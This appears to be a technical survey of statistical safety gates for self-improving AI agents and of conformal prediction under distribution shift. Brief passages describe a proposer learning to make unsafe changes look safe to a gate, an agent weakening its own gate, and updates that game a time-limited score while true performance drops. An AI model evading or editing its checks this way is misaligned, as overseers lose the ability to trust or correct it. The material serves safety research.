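If each recalibration has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe version, the chance of at least one such error in ten recalibrations is about 40% when the errors are independent and can reach 50% when they aren't. To keep the total chance at or below δ, developers can set a smaller error level for each round so that the levels sum to at most δ over all rounds. Statisticians call this alpha spending.

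| Round | δ/40, for 40 planned rounds | δ/[k(k+1)] | δ/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.125% | 0.83% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.125% | 0.045% | 0.0049% |
| 40 | 0.125% | 0.003% | 0.000000000005% |

The last two schedules work for any number of rounds. Liu and Xiong use δ/2ᵏ, which leaves almost nothing for late rounds.

Stricter levels require only moderately more testing when the developers only need to show that a version is safe. At a level of 5%, 59 harmless answers are enough to show that the risk is below 5%. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/level, so the middle schedule requires 151 in round 10 and 203 in round 40.

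A Gödel machine, a theoretical self-rewriting program, needs a formal proof before each change. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace that proof with a statistical test. Their guarantee covers the whole run, even though each candidate depends on everything that happened before. It requires each test to be valid given that history, so they fix the candidate before drawing the test data. Small improvements are much harder to confirm than large ones.

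A change that beats the current version in 55% of comparisons has a calculated 29% chance of being accepted by the test at a 5% level with at most 512 comparisons, but only a 4.6% chance at the tenth attempt. The best possible test would raise these chances to 73% and 15%. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, the shared budget cut the share of runs with any non-improving change from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the changes it prevented had no effect, and final performance was lower than with separate 5% tests in all four settings.

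*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reuses this spending scheme and adds a correction for how accepted edits change the data used to judge the agent. Wu and colleagues note that this combination has not been proved safe.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Developers who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good will exceed the stated error rate of an ordinary test. An anytime-valid test remains correct however often they look. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a simple betting version:

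1. Give the candidate and the current version the same questions, and ignore those that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet half of it on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. Accept the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, but after one early loss it takes ten wins.

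This 5% applies to each candidate. Over 200 useless candidates, the guarantee allows an average of up to ten false acceptances. ZayxShawn left out a correction across rounds because the version tested was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

### Why a reused validation set misleads

Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises their score on one small validation set. Suppose the set has 40 questions, and the current version and the changed one are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other. The changed version then has about a 45% chance of scoring higher. If the developers retest the winner in the next round, its new score won't reflect that earlier luck, and another change that makes no difference has the same chance of being accepted. In ZayxShawn's tests on small language models, where there was no large improvement to find, this rule accepted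 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were no improvement. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

Reusing the same questions causes a further problem, because the agent learns something about them from each decision, and later candidates can exploit it. How much they can exploit depends on how much information the agent receives. If the agent sees only "accept" or "reject" and otherwise follows a fixed procedure, 20 rounds can produce at most about a million different candidates, one for each possible history. A bound that covers all of them at once needs 5.6 times as much data as a bound for one candidate. If the agent also sees exact scores or the questions themselves, there are far more possible candidates.

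Drawing new random questions from the same pool doesn't fully solve this. Wu and colleagues prove that such draws give a valid test of accuracy on that pool, even if some questions have appeared before. But an assistant that has memorized the pool would rightly pass this test without being any better for new patients.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, raise the required evidence in proportion to the chance that a question has already been used. Their proof assumes an upper limit on the bias from reuse, which they cannot estimate from data. On one benchmark, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 23% without the correction to zero with a correction three times the default.

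### Allowing some bad updates

Gao and colleagues also relax the goal with a method called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace, rather than the chance of accepting any such update. Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass, because one error is then a smaller share of the accepted updates. With a 30% limit and 30 rounds, the basic rule tests at the 1% level until the first acceptance, then at 2%, and at 3% after the second.

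They compared TRUST with other rules on three question-answering and coding benchmarks, using two language models. Under a simple rule that kept every update with a higher score, an average of 46% of accepted updates were not real improvements, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, which control the chance of making even one error, accepted three updates in all runs combined. The average final gain was 24.8 percentage points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule, so most of TRUST's benefit was in avoiding temporary losses.

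Limiting the share of accepted updates that are bad works better for performance than for safety, because a single bad update could be disastrous. With ten accepted updates, a 30% limit allows three bad ones on average.

Small losses can also add up over several updates. In these experiments, an update counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, so three accepted updates could each lower it by 9 points, for a total of 27, without any of them counting as unacceptable. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this gradual decline, which they call bio-creep, in updates to medical prediction software. Developers can prevent it by also comparing each candidate with the first version, which is a form of anchoring.

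### A ceiling on the number of accepted improvements

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines whether a gate can accept improvements indefinitely while its total risk stays limited. The gate measures some features of each proposed change, then accepts or rejects the change. It accepts an unsafe change with probability f and a safe one with probability t.

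The likelihood ratio between the features of safe and unsafe changes links t and f. If that ratio never exceeds W, then t ≤ W · f, by the same argument that gave R(π) ≤ W · R(π₀). Over all rounds, the sum of the t's is at most W times the sum of the f's, so a finite risk budget allows only a finite expected number of acceptances. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for tests whose evidence has a bounded likelihood ratio.

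When the ratio has no maximum, Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality. For any a > 1,

t ≤ (average of ratioᵃ over unsafe changes)^(1/a) · f^(1 − 1/a).

If the features follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart (a separation of 1), setting a = 3 gives t ≤ 2.72 · f^(2/3). If the false acceptance rate f is 1/n² in round n, the expected number of safe changes accepted stays below 10, however many rounds are run.

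For a fixed number of proposals, Scrivens calculates the exact ceiling. The calculation for a million proposals, a total risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1 is:

1. The best plan divides the budget equally, because each further increase in f buys a smaller increase in t. Each proposal therefore gets f = 0.000001.
2. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate must set its threshold 4.753 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve.
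3. The safe curve is centred one standard deviation higher, so the threshold is 3.753 above its centre. A share of 0.0000872 of safe changes exceeds it.
4. A million proposals, all of them safe, would therefore yield 87.2 acceptances on average.

The ceiling grows very slowly, from 9.2 for a hundred proposals to 33 for ten thousand. A budget of 1 is also generous, because if all million proposals were unsafe, at least one would pass with 63% probability. A budget of 0.05 lowers the ceiling to about 7.6.

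The result is less absolute than Scrivens's term "impossibility" suggests. The proof covers false acceptance rates that shrink like 1/nᵖ with p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that rates such as 1/(n · ln² n), which shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, can allow unlimited acceptances. The ceiling still applies to any finite number of proposals.

### What the ceiling assumes

The number 87 depends heavily on the separation, which is a property of the evidence the gate collects.

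| Separation | Ceiling for a million proposals, budget 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated or physical control systems, where the ceiling is close to one acceptance. But the theorem holds the features fixed, while developers can test a promising candidate on more questions. Separation grows with the square root of the number of independent test results. A gate with a separation of 1 needs about 23 times as much evidence per proposal to accept half of all safe changes at the same false acceptance rate. For a million times as many proposals, it needs about 50 times the original amount. The ceiling is therefore better understood as a limit on what a gate can achieve with a fixed amount of evidence per proposal. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues,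 2026) also concludes that the costs of verification and evaluation determine how far an agent can improve by editing its own prompts, code and tools.

More testing doesn't remove all the overlap between safe and unsafe changes, because some changes are barely safe, others are barely unsafe, and no practical test can tell them apart. Developers can reject anything near the boundary, but this also excludes some safe improvements.

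The assumption that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay fixed may not hold. The ceiling rises if a better proposer makes safe changes easier to recognize, but falls if the proposer learns what the gate accepts and produces unsafe changes with the features of safe ones. Scrivens extends the impossibility result to changing distributions if the divergence between safe and unsafe changes stays below a fixed limit and the false acceptance rates shrink fast enough.

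### Accepting only small changes to a verified system

Scrivens contrasts this gate with a verifier that accepts any change within a fixed radius of a system already known to be safe:

radius = safety margin / sensitivity.

The margin is how far the system's behaviour is from causing harm, and the sensitivity is the most that behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. If a robot stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle and a unit change in its parameters moves its path by at most 5 centimetres, any change of less than 2 units is safe. A verifier that accepts only changes below such a limit has a false acceptance rate of zero, so it can accept 500,000 of a million safe proposals without using any risk budget.

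The ceiling requires overlap, meaning that no set of features occurs only among safe changes. Every change inside the radius is safe, so there is no overlap for a gate that takes the parameters themselves as input, and the ceiling doesn't apply to it. Its advantage comes from the known margin and sensitivity, which a gate given only a few summary features can't use.

All 500,000 acceptances also lie within one radius of the first verified system. If each accepted change moved the system by 1% of the radius in the same direction, it would reach the edge after 100 rounds. To go further, the developers must verify a new centre and measure its margin, just as they must recalibrate to move beyond a ratio cap.

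A test on GPT-2, a small language model, shows how hard the sensitivity is to establish. Scrivens defined safety as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes within the chosen radius passed. But the sensitivity was estimated from 100 random directions, then multiplied by five as a safety margin. With 147,456 adjustable parameters, a random direction typically has only 1/384 of its length along any particular direction. If perplexity depends mainly on one direction, random probes can underestimate the sensitivity by a factor in the hundreds, and an optimizer may move in exactly that direction. Scrivens also derived a formula that doesn't rely on random probes, but for a model architecture of about 7 billion parameters it allows only about two training steps.

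### Capacity limits and the two-gate rule

The earlier count of a million possible candidates is a simple example of a capacity limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a set of decision rules can label in every possible way. Their main theorem is that a learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution exists if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

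For example, an agent may classify patients by whether a polynomial of one measurement is positive. Polynomials of degree d have capacity d + 1. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, the degree can grow without limit, and each step looks justified on the agent's data. Changing only the training procedure, such as the learning rate, doesn't increase capacity.

Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if

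- the new version stays within a collection of rules that the developers fixed in advance, with capacity at most K, and
- its validation error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.

ε is the largest possible gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the collection. The old version may look up to ε worse than it is and the new one up to ε better, so a measured gain of 2ε + τ implies a true gain of at least τ. Since the bound covers the whole collection, developers can reuse one validation set for any number of rounds, provided they didn't use it to choose K, ε or τ. Requiring this gain also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error starts at 20%, the best reachable error is 5% and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 15 changes.

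The amount of data required grows with capacity. Ignoring constant factors, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). With K = 100 and 1,000 validation cases, ε is about 32 percentage points, so hardly any candidate could pass. With 100,000 cases, it is about 3 points. For neural networks with billions of parameters, the bound would usually be vacuous. But the theorem covers every possible distribution, and real data may be much easier, so a vacuous bound doesn't mean that such networks fail to learn.

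Wang and colleagues add that the rule works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that can edit its own gate needs another protected gate for those edits, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

### Why no automated gate is complete

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that remains even with unlimited data. For unrestricted programs, no gate can reach a decision on every proposed change while accepting all improvements and rejecting everything else.

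The proof constructs a new version that contains a copy of the gate and uses it to evaluate its own code. This version performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. No randomized gate can keep its error probability below one third for every pair of programs. Hiding the gate makes the harmful program harder to find, but the program still exists.

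Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and one that requires a formal proof can accept some good changes but rejects infinitely many others. Developers can also restrict the problem by scoring each program under a time limit and considering a fixed number of proposals. A program that runs the gate inside itself then exceeds the time limit and scores zero. Testing every proposal reliably finds an improvement in the time-limited score if there is one, but the improvement may not hold without the time limit.

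Repeated updates can raise that score while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions that each turn one slow success into a fast one and another slow success into a failure. With six tasks:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
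| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the general version by Moser and colleagues, k such updates on 2k tasks raise the measured score from 0 to k, while the number of tasks actually solved drops by half. The decline doesn't come from statistical error, so neither alpha spending nor fresh validation data would reveal it, but an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would. If the medical assistant's usual loss covers only the first week after an answer, the equivalent is to check occasionally for harms that appear only months later.

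### When safe behaviour reveals too little

Recalibration also assumes that an agent can safely collect the evidence it needs for its next step. Saligrama (2026) shows in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* that this can be impossible. In the main example, a machine earns more when it runs harder. A healthy machine can run at full power indefinitely, but on a worn one each command u uses up θu² of a fixed heat allowance d₀, where θ measures the wear. The controller can infer the machine's condition only from a noisy signal with variance σ², whose mean is θu if the machine is worn and zero if it is healthy.

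Before the controller exceeds the worn machine's allowance, the sum of u² is at most d₀/θ. The KL divergence between the two possible sets of observations is θ²/(2σ²) times that sum, so it is at most

θ · d₀ / (2σ²).

This limit doesn't depend on how long the controller waits. Gentler commands preserve the allowance but reveal less, in exactly the same proportion.

If the probability of damage over T steps must be at most 1/T², the evidence needed for full adaptation grows like 2 · ln T. For θ = 1, d₀ = 4 and σ = 1, the controller can safely collect 2 units of evidence, but full adaptation in a run of 1,000 steps requires about 13. Even if the machine is healthy, every safe controller then loses at least about 7% of the reward it could have gained had it known the machine was healthy, and the total loss grows in proportion to T.

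An agent does better when it can repeat a safe, informative experiment without using up its margin. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is safe and reveals how well the brakes work. Over T steps, the controller's total extra loss relative to one that already knows how well the brakes work then grows only like √(T · ln T), so the average extra loss per step approaches zero.

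## Experiments in which the researchers set the distribution shift

Developers can't normally check a guarantee about a new policy without deploying that policy. Researchers avoid this problem by creating a shift within data whose outcomes they already know. They calibrate a method on one part of the data, then test it on another part with a different mix of cases. They often know the exact likelihood ratios because they chose the formula that produced the shift.

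### Three grades of shift in engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used seven public data sets. In each one, a model predicts a number and reports an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They tested the intervals under three conditions:

- With no shift, the test cases are a random sample of the same data as the calibration records.
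- Under a soft shift, old and new cases overlap, but the new ones lie mostly towards one end of a chosen variable, such as temperature. In six of the data sets, a case one standard deviation above average on that variable has 4.5 times the weight of an average case.
- Under a hard shift, the old data contain little or nothing like the new cases.

| Predicted quantity | New cases in the hard shift |
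|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Samples older than any in the old data |
| Heating demand of buildings | Designs with more glazing |
| Output of a power plant | The hottest quarter of hours |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | Higher speeds |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine | Higher speeds |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Engines with an additional type of fault |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap street sensor | The sensor's first winter |

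The researchers compared 12 methods and tuned each one on old data only. Only the weighted conformal method can abstain, which it does by returning an infinite interval. The other eleven always return a finite interval. The table shows average coverage for seven of the methods, and its last column gives interval width under the hard shift as a share of the predicted quantity's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
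|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal with adaptive width | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

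Average coverage under the soft shift looks tolerable, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. In three of the data sets, the subgroups were ranges of the variable that shifted, so the worst subgroup was the one furthest from the old data.

Under the hard shift, a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, kept more coverage by giving wide intervals. With its default settings, it covered every case in the ship-turbine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity, which makes them vacuous. Methods built on decision trees gave narrow intervals that were wrong, because a tree predicts the same value for every case beyond the edge of its data. For the most glazed buildings, two of these methods predicted an average heating demand of 22.8 kWh per square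 metre, the value they had learned for less glazed ones. The real average was 25.4, and the tree-based intervals contained only 2–4% of the true values.

The researchers couldn't tell from tests on old data which methods or settings would extrapolate well. Improvements on held-out old data predicted improvements under the soft shift, but had practically no correlation with performance under the hard shift.

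### When the weighted method abstained

Under the soft shift, the weighted method abstained on up to 76% of cases.

| Data set | ESS, soft | Abstained, soft | ESS, hard | Abstained, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% |
| Building heating | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% |
| Street sensor | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% |
| Ship turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% |
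| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% |

The yacht data are an extreme case. By a rough calculation, the soft shift left about 22 calibration records, and a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 even when all the weights are equal. All four data sets with an effective sample size above 120 had almost no abstentions.

Under the hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 98% of cases in the five data sets with no overlap. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because the true likelihood ratio is infinite there and the old records contain no information about the new cases.

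The effective sample size (ESS) was a poor warning of abstention in these five data sets. For building heating, it was higher under the hard shift than under the soft one (47 against 12), yet the method abstained on every case under the hard shift. Abstention also depends on the new case's own weight, which the ESS leaves out. Developers who watched only the ESS would have thought the hard shift safer than the soft one.

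On the concrete data, the method also answered 3% of the hard-shift cases, about 40 over five runs, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those. It answered them because its estimated weights were too low. The correct weights were infinite and would have made it abstain on all of them.

### The test with exact weights

Under the soft shift, poor weight estimates might also explain the abstentions. Lawal and colleagues could check this in six data sets, where their own formula gave the exact weights. They kept the fitted models and replaced the estimated weights with the exact ones.

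The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. Its coverage on the cases it answered was 94% with exact weights and 95% with estimated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the extra abstentions came from the concrete data, where the exact weights reduced the ESS from 38 to 28 and raised the abstention rate from 26% to 35%. The estimated weights were probably more even because the program that produced them penalized extreme estimates.

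If estimation errors had caused the abstentions, exact weights would have removed them. The main limit was therefore the small number of records resembling the new cases, so developers in this position need more such records rather than a better estimate of the ratio. However, the test used only one strength of soft shift, and it doesn't apply where old and new cases don't overlap. Accurate weights matter a great deal in that situation, as the concrete answers show.

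### The airfoil experiment

Researchers have used ESS to explain these results since the first test of weighted conformal prediction. In that test, Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils, the cross-sections of aircraft wings. They fitted a model to a quarter of the data and calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter. From the remaining half, they drew a shifted test set that favoured certain values of two of the five inputs. They repeated this with 5,000 random splits.

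| Test | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shift, exact weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but the smaller effective sample made coverage vary more from split to split than it had without a shift.

But the weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted ones calibrated on only as many records as the ESS. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute this to the model, which they had fitted to the old mix of cases. When they estimated the weights with a random forest, one of their two estimators, about 2% of cases got a 100% probability of belonging to the new data, which made their weights infinite. They prevented this by capping the estimated probability at 99%.

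As the bolder assistant showed, the ESS also doesn't depend on which records have the large weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts that would each reduce 1,000 records to an ESS of about 440. For a 90% target, the paper's variances imply that the records are equivalent to about 370 ordinary ones if the shift gives more weight to cases with large prediction errors, and about 790 if it gives more weight to cases with small errors. They are equivalent to 440 only when the weights are unrelated to the errors.

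### Which valid method gave the narrowest intervals

Coverage can be correct on average but too low for many individual calibration samples. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured how often this happens in a simulation with 200 records, a 10% limit on errors and new cases concentrated where the data are noisiest. Two rules that ignored the shift exceeded the limit in 85% and 92% of 10,000 trials. Weighted conformal risk control kept the average error at 9.5% but exceeded the limit in 43% of trials. A Bayesian version designed for high confidence exceeded it in 5%, with intervals 22% longer. The failure rate with exact weights was 6.7%, so they didn't improve on estimated ones here either.

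Pournaderi compared several methods that keep the error rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, and measured how much wider their intervals were than ordinary weighted intervals, whose error rate exceeded 5% in about half of all calibration samples. The methods included the weighted percentile with a safety margin, rejection sampling (which keeps each record with probability w/W), and the simple method of ignoring the weights and allowing for the total variation. The comparison also included clipped versions.

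| Shift | Calibration records | Narrowest valid method | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, W = 4 | 2,000 | Rejection sampling | 10% |
| Rare subgroup, W = 21 | 2,000 | No weights, total variation allowance | 12% |
| Rare subgroup, W = 21 | 20,000 | Weighted percentile | 5% |
| Shifted bell curve, W = 33 | 2,000 | Clipped rejection sampling | 28% |
| Shifted bell curve, W = 33 | 20,000 | Clipped rejection sampling, by a hair | 7% |

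Rejection sampling does well when a large part of the new population has weights near W. When only a rare subgroup has large weights, it discards about 20 of every 21 records to account for 1% of the new cases, while the weighted percentile keeps them all. The total variation allowance doesn't shrink with more data, so it works best with small samples.

Some guarantees became vacuous well before the data ran out. With 2,000 records and a rarer subgroup (W = 51), unclipped rejection sampling returned an infinite interval for more than half of the calibration samples. Pournaderi also searched for the smallest margin that would have kept failures to 5% in these simulations, and it widened the intervals by only 6%. Developers couldn't find that margin in practice, because the search used the true error rates, but its small size shows that much of the intervals' extra width came from allowing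 for worse cases than the one tested.

The results on real data were similar. Pournaderi imposed shifts with W between 7 and 58 on four datasets, covering wine, abalone, concrete and a power plant, this time with a 10% error limit. A margin based on W alone was vacuous for three of the four. Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest valid intervals for all four, with an extra width of 8% to 51%. At W = 4, the extra width from the weighted percentile was within two percentage points of that from clipped rejection sampling, except on the concrete data, which had only 500 calibration records.

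A drawback of rejection sampling is that its results depend on which records are randomly kept, and average widths don't show this variation. Pournaderi fixed a set of 5,000 records and repeated the random selection 300 times. For the smooth shift, coverage ranged from 94.4% to 96.9%. For the rare subgroup and the bell curve, coverage ranged from about 93% to 99.6%, and widths ranged from 0.76 to 1.41 times the width from the weighted percentile. The random selection contributed about as much variation as drawing new calibration data, so two teams with identical records could reach quite different conclusions about the same system.

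### The cost of estimating the shift

To use the weighted percentile, developers need the chi-squared divergence and the tail average, which they usually have to estimate from unlabelled old cases. For the smooth shift, 10,000 such cases were enough. With 5,000 calibration records, the extra width was 8.0% when Pournaderi used the estimates and 7.7% when he used the exact values.

For the rare subgroup, the same number of unlabelled cases raised the extra width from about 10% to 29%. Pournaderi used half of these cases to compute confidence limits, and that half contained only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. Using a hundred thousand cases reduced the extra width to 18%, and using a million reduced it to 13%. An AI developer can generate unlabelled answers cheaply, so needing more of them is a smaller problem than needing more harm labels.

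Estimating the ratio for each case was harder. In a test with five inputs, one standard estimator put the largest weight at about 36, when it was actually 4. This made the guarantee vacuous, although the errors in the weights would have changed coverage by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the errors involved inputs that did not affect prediction accuracy. An agent that logs its own action probabilities avoids this problem.

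### Changes in outcomes that weights can't correct

Using any of these weights means assuming that the inputs change but the outcome for a given input doesn't, which *JAWS* (2022) calls a strong but common assumption. Reweighting can change how much an old record counts, but not the outcome it lists. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, so that taking two is now an overdose. The question and the answer haven't changed, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the records still list the advice to take two tablets as harmless.

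Two of Lawal and colleagues' hard shifts were of this kind, changing the relation between the sensor readings and the quantity to be predicted. The jet engines with the additional fault produced readings much like those of the old engines, and at most 1.6% of the street sensor's winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input.

For the jet engines, the ESS was 367 under the hard shift, slightly above the 344 without a shift. The weighted method answered 63% of these cases and covered 97% of those. For the street sensor, it answered 32% and covered 95% of those. These are good results, but the theory doesn't guarantee them, and similar-looking readings could equally have occurred with a large change.

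Without weights, the same conformal method covered 86–93% of the sensor's readings in each month from December to March. On held-out readings from before December, the tested methods covered 93–97%. Coverage fell as soon as winter began, so developers could not have anticipated the drop from coverage in the earlier months. To detect such a change, they need labelled outcomes from the new conditions.

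Across the 11 methods that always answered, average coverage was 81% for these two shifts and 46% for the five extrapolations. The changes in outcomes therefore reduced coverage less in this benchmark, but they were much harder to notice.

### Shifts that come from a search

The researchers chose the direction of each shift without using the prediction errors on individual cases. An agent that searches for high scores, however, tends to pick options whose scores are too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the agent picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options. A 95% interval that ignores the search misses the true value for 5% of options picked at random, but for 92% of the winners. Ignoring the shift in the airfoil experiment raised the miss rate only from about 10% to 18%.

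In principle, reweighting can correct for this search by giving more weight to records with high scores. But picking the best of 100 options makes the top-scoring ones up to 100 times as likely as before. With 1,000 records and a 5% error rate, the interval is finite only if that ratio is below 52.6, so about half of the selected options would get an infinite interval.

The imposed shifts were also independent of the calibration outcomes, so the ordinary weights were correct. When an agent has learned from those outcomes, the correction requires the more complicated feedback weights, which these experiments didn't test. The experiments changed only a few variables at a time, and the largest weight in Pournaderi's real data was 58, far below the weights that long answers from a language model can produce.

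## Experiments in which the agent chooses how far to move

Protein engineers cause this kind of shift whenever they let a model trained on measured proteins choose new ones. Fannjiang and colleagues tested their feedback weights on two protein-design problems using existing laboratory measurements, so they could look up the true value of every design.

### Designing brighter proteins

One problem was to design a brighter fluorescent protein. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and a laboratory had measured the red and blue brightness of all 8,192 (2¹³) combinations. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 of them, then drew a new design with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness).

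The setting λ controls how strongly the search favors proteins that the model predicts will be bright. At λ = 0, every combination is equally likely to be chosen, as in the training records. At λ = 6, a protein is about 400 times as likely to be chosen as another whose predicted brightness is one unit lower. Most combinations have a blue brightness below 0.5, but many designs at λ = 4 or 6 reached about 1.5.

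For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every setting and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ rose and narrowed with more records. With 96 records at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals were vacuous because they spanned the library's whole range of brightness. This may be because of the conformal ceiling, which for a 90% target is a likelihood ratio of about 11 with 96 records and about 43 with 384.

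The best λ differed between the two colours. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often the low end of a design's interval was above the true brightness of one of the parents. For blue, this happened more often as λ rose to 6, but for red it happened less often beyond λ = 2, because the intervals widened faster than predicted brightness rose. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would have kept raising λ for both colours.

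The ordinary weights, which ignore that the design depends on the records, usually gave unnecessarily wide intervals. The difference from the feedback weights was largest with few records and a high λ, when a single record can change the design distribution most.

### Virus shells and infinite intervals

The other problem concerned the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Most variants of the shell fail to assemble around their genetic cargo, and engineers want variants that succeed more often. Fannjiang and colleagues had measurements of about 8.6 million variants. They set aside a million, trained a neural network on the rest and used the network to build design distributions with λ from 1 to 7. They used 10,000 of the million as calibration records and drew designs from the other 990,000 by rejection sampling.

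Coverage was very close to 90% for all seven distributions. From λ = 1 to λ = 4, the designs improved while the intervals hardly widened, and almost none were infinite. Both the width and the share of infinite intervals began to rise at λ = 5, and at λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinite interval. Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that λ = 4 or 5 was a reasonable compromise.

The number of designs that survived rejection sampling, a rough guide to the distances involved, fell from several thousand at λ = 1 to fewer than ten at λ = 7. The share of accepted draws is one divided by the largest weight, so that weight must have risen from a few hundred to more than 100,000. With 10,000 records and a 90% target, the ceiling on that weight is about 1,100, so the theory predicts infinite intervals at λ = 7.

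*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) reports the same pattern for forecasts of a whole probability distribution. The method sets upper and lower limits on the distribution, and can use a range of weights when the exact weights are unknown. In tests that included biomolecular design, the gap between the limits grew with the shift and shrank with more data.

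### Several rounds of design

A real design project runs for several rounds, and each new measurement changes the next proposal. Prinster and colleagues (2024) simulated this with the fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 measured proteins and adding one design per round for five rounds at λ = 8. Weights that accounted for the two most recent rounds kept coverage above the target throughout. Feedback weights for a single round were adequate at first but lost coverage in rounds two to four because their intervals were too narrow. An error in the weights can therefore make intervals too narrow as well as too wide.

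With a neural network, 32 training records and 32 separate calibration records, the weights had to account for the last three rounds to maintain coverage through all ten rounds of the test. Extending them to four rounds made almost no difference, which supports using only the most recent rounds. The intervals were still occasionally infinite. With 32 calibration records, even a 90% interval becomes infinite at a ratio of about 3.6.

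They also tested active learning, in which an agent chooses the data it learns from. The agent requested the label of one data point per round, favouring points where its model was most uncertain. Over 70 rounds on four data sets, intervals with weights for three rounds kept their target coverage. Unweighted intervals, intervals with weights for a single round, and a method that adjusts its intervals after each miss all lost coverage.

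### Capping the agent's choices

The same paper contains an early version of the ratio cap. Before each choice, the agent limited how strongly it could favour any point. It set this limit as high as possible while keeping intervals based on single-round weights finite.

The cap removed every infinite interval on all four data sets without reducing coverage. With the cap, the model's error sometimes fell more slowly at first, but on most data sets the final error was similar with and without it. The limit loosened as records accumulated, so the agent took small steps at first and larger ones later.

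This cap depends only on the amount of evidence, so it would be the same whether a hundred of an agent's records were harmful or none were. Conformal policy control also uses the recorded losses to set its ratio cap. Prinster and colleagues tested this method with three kinds of agent.

| Task | Agent's model | What counts as a violation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Gaussian process | Choosing a record labelled infeasible | 20% |
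| Sequence design | Language model with 14 million parameters | Proposing a sequence with a forbidden pair of symbols | Several, with the best results above 60% |
| Bayesian optimization | Gaussian process and a classifier | Choosing a point outside the allowed region | 40% |

### Active learning with a 20% tolerance

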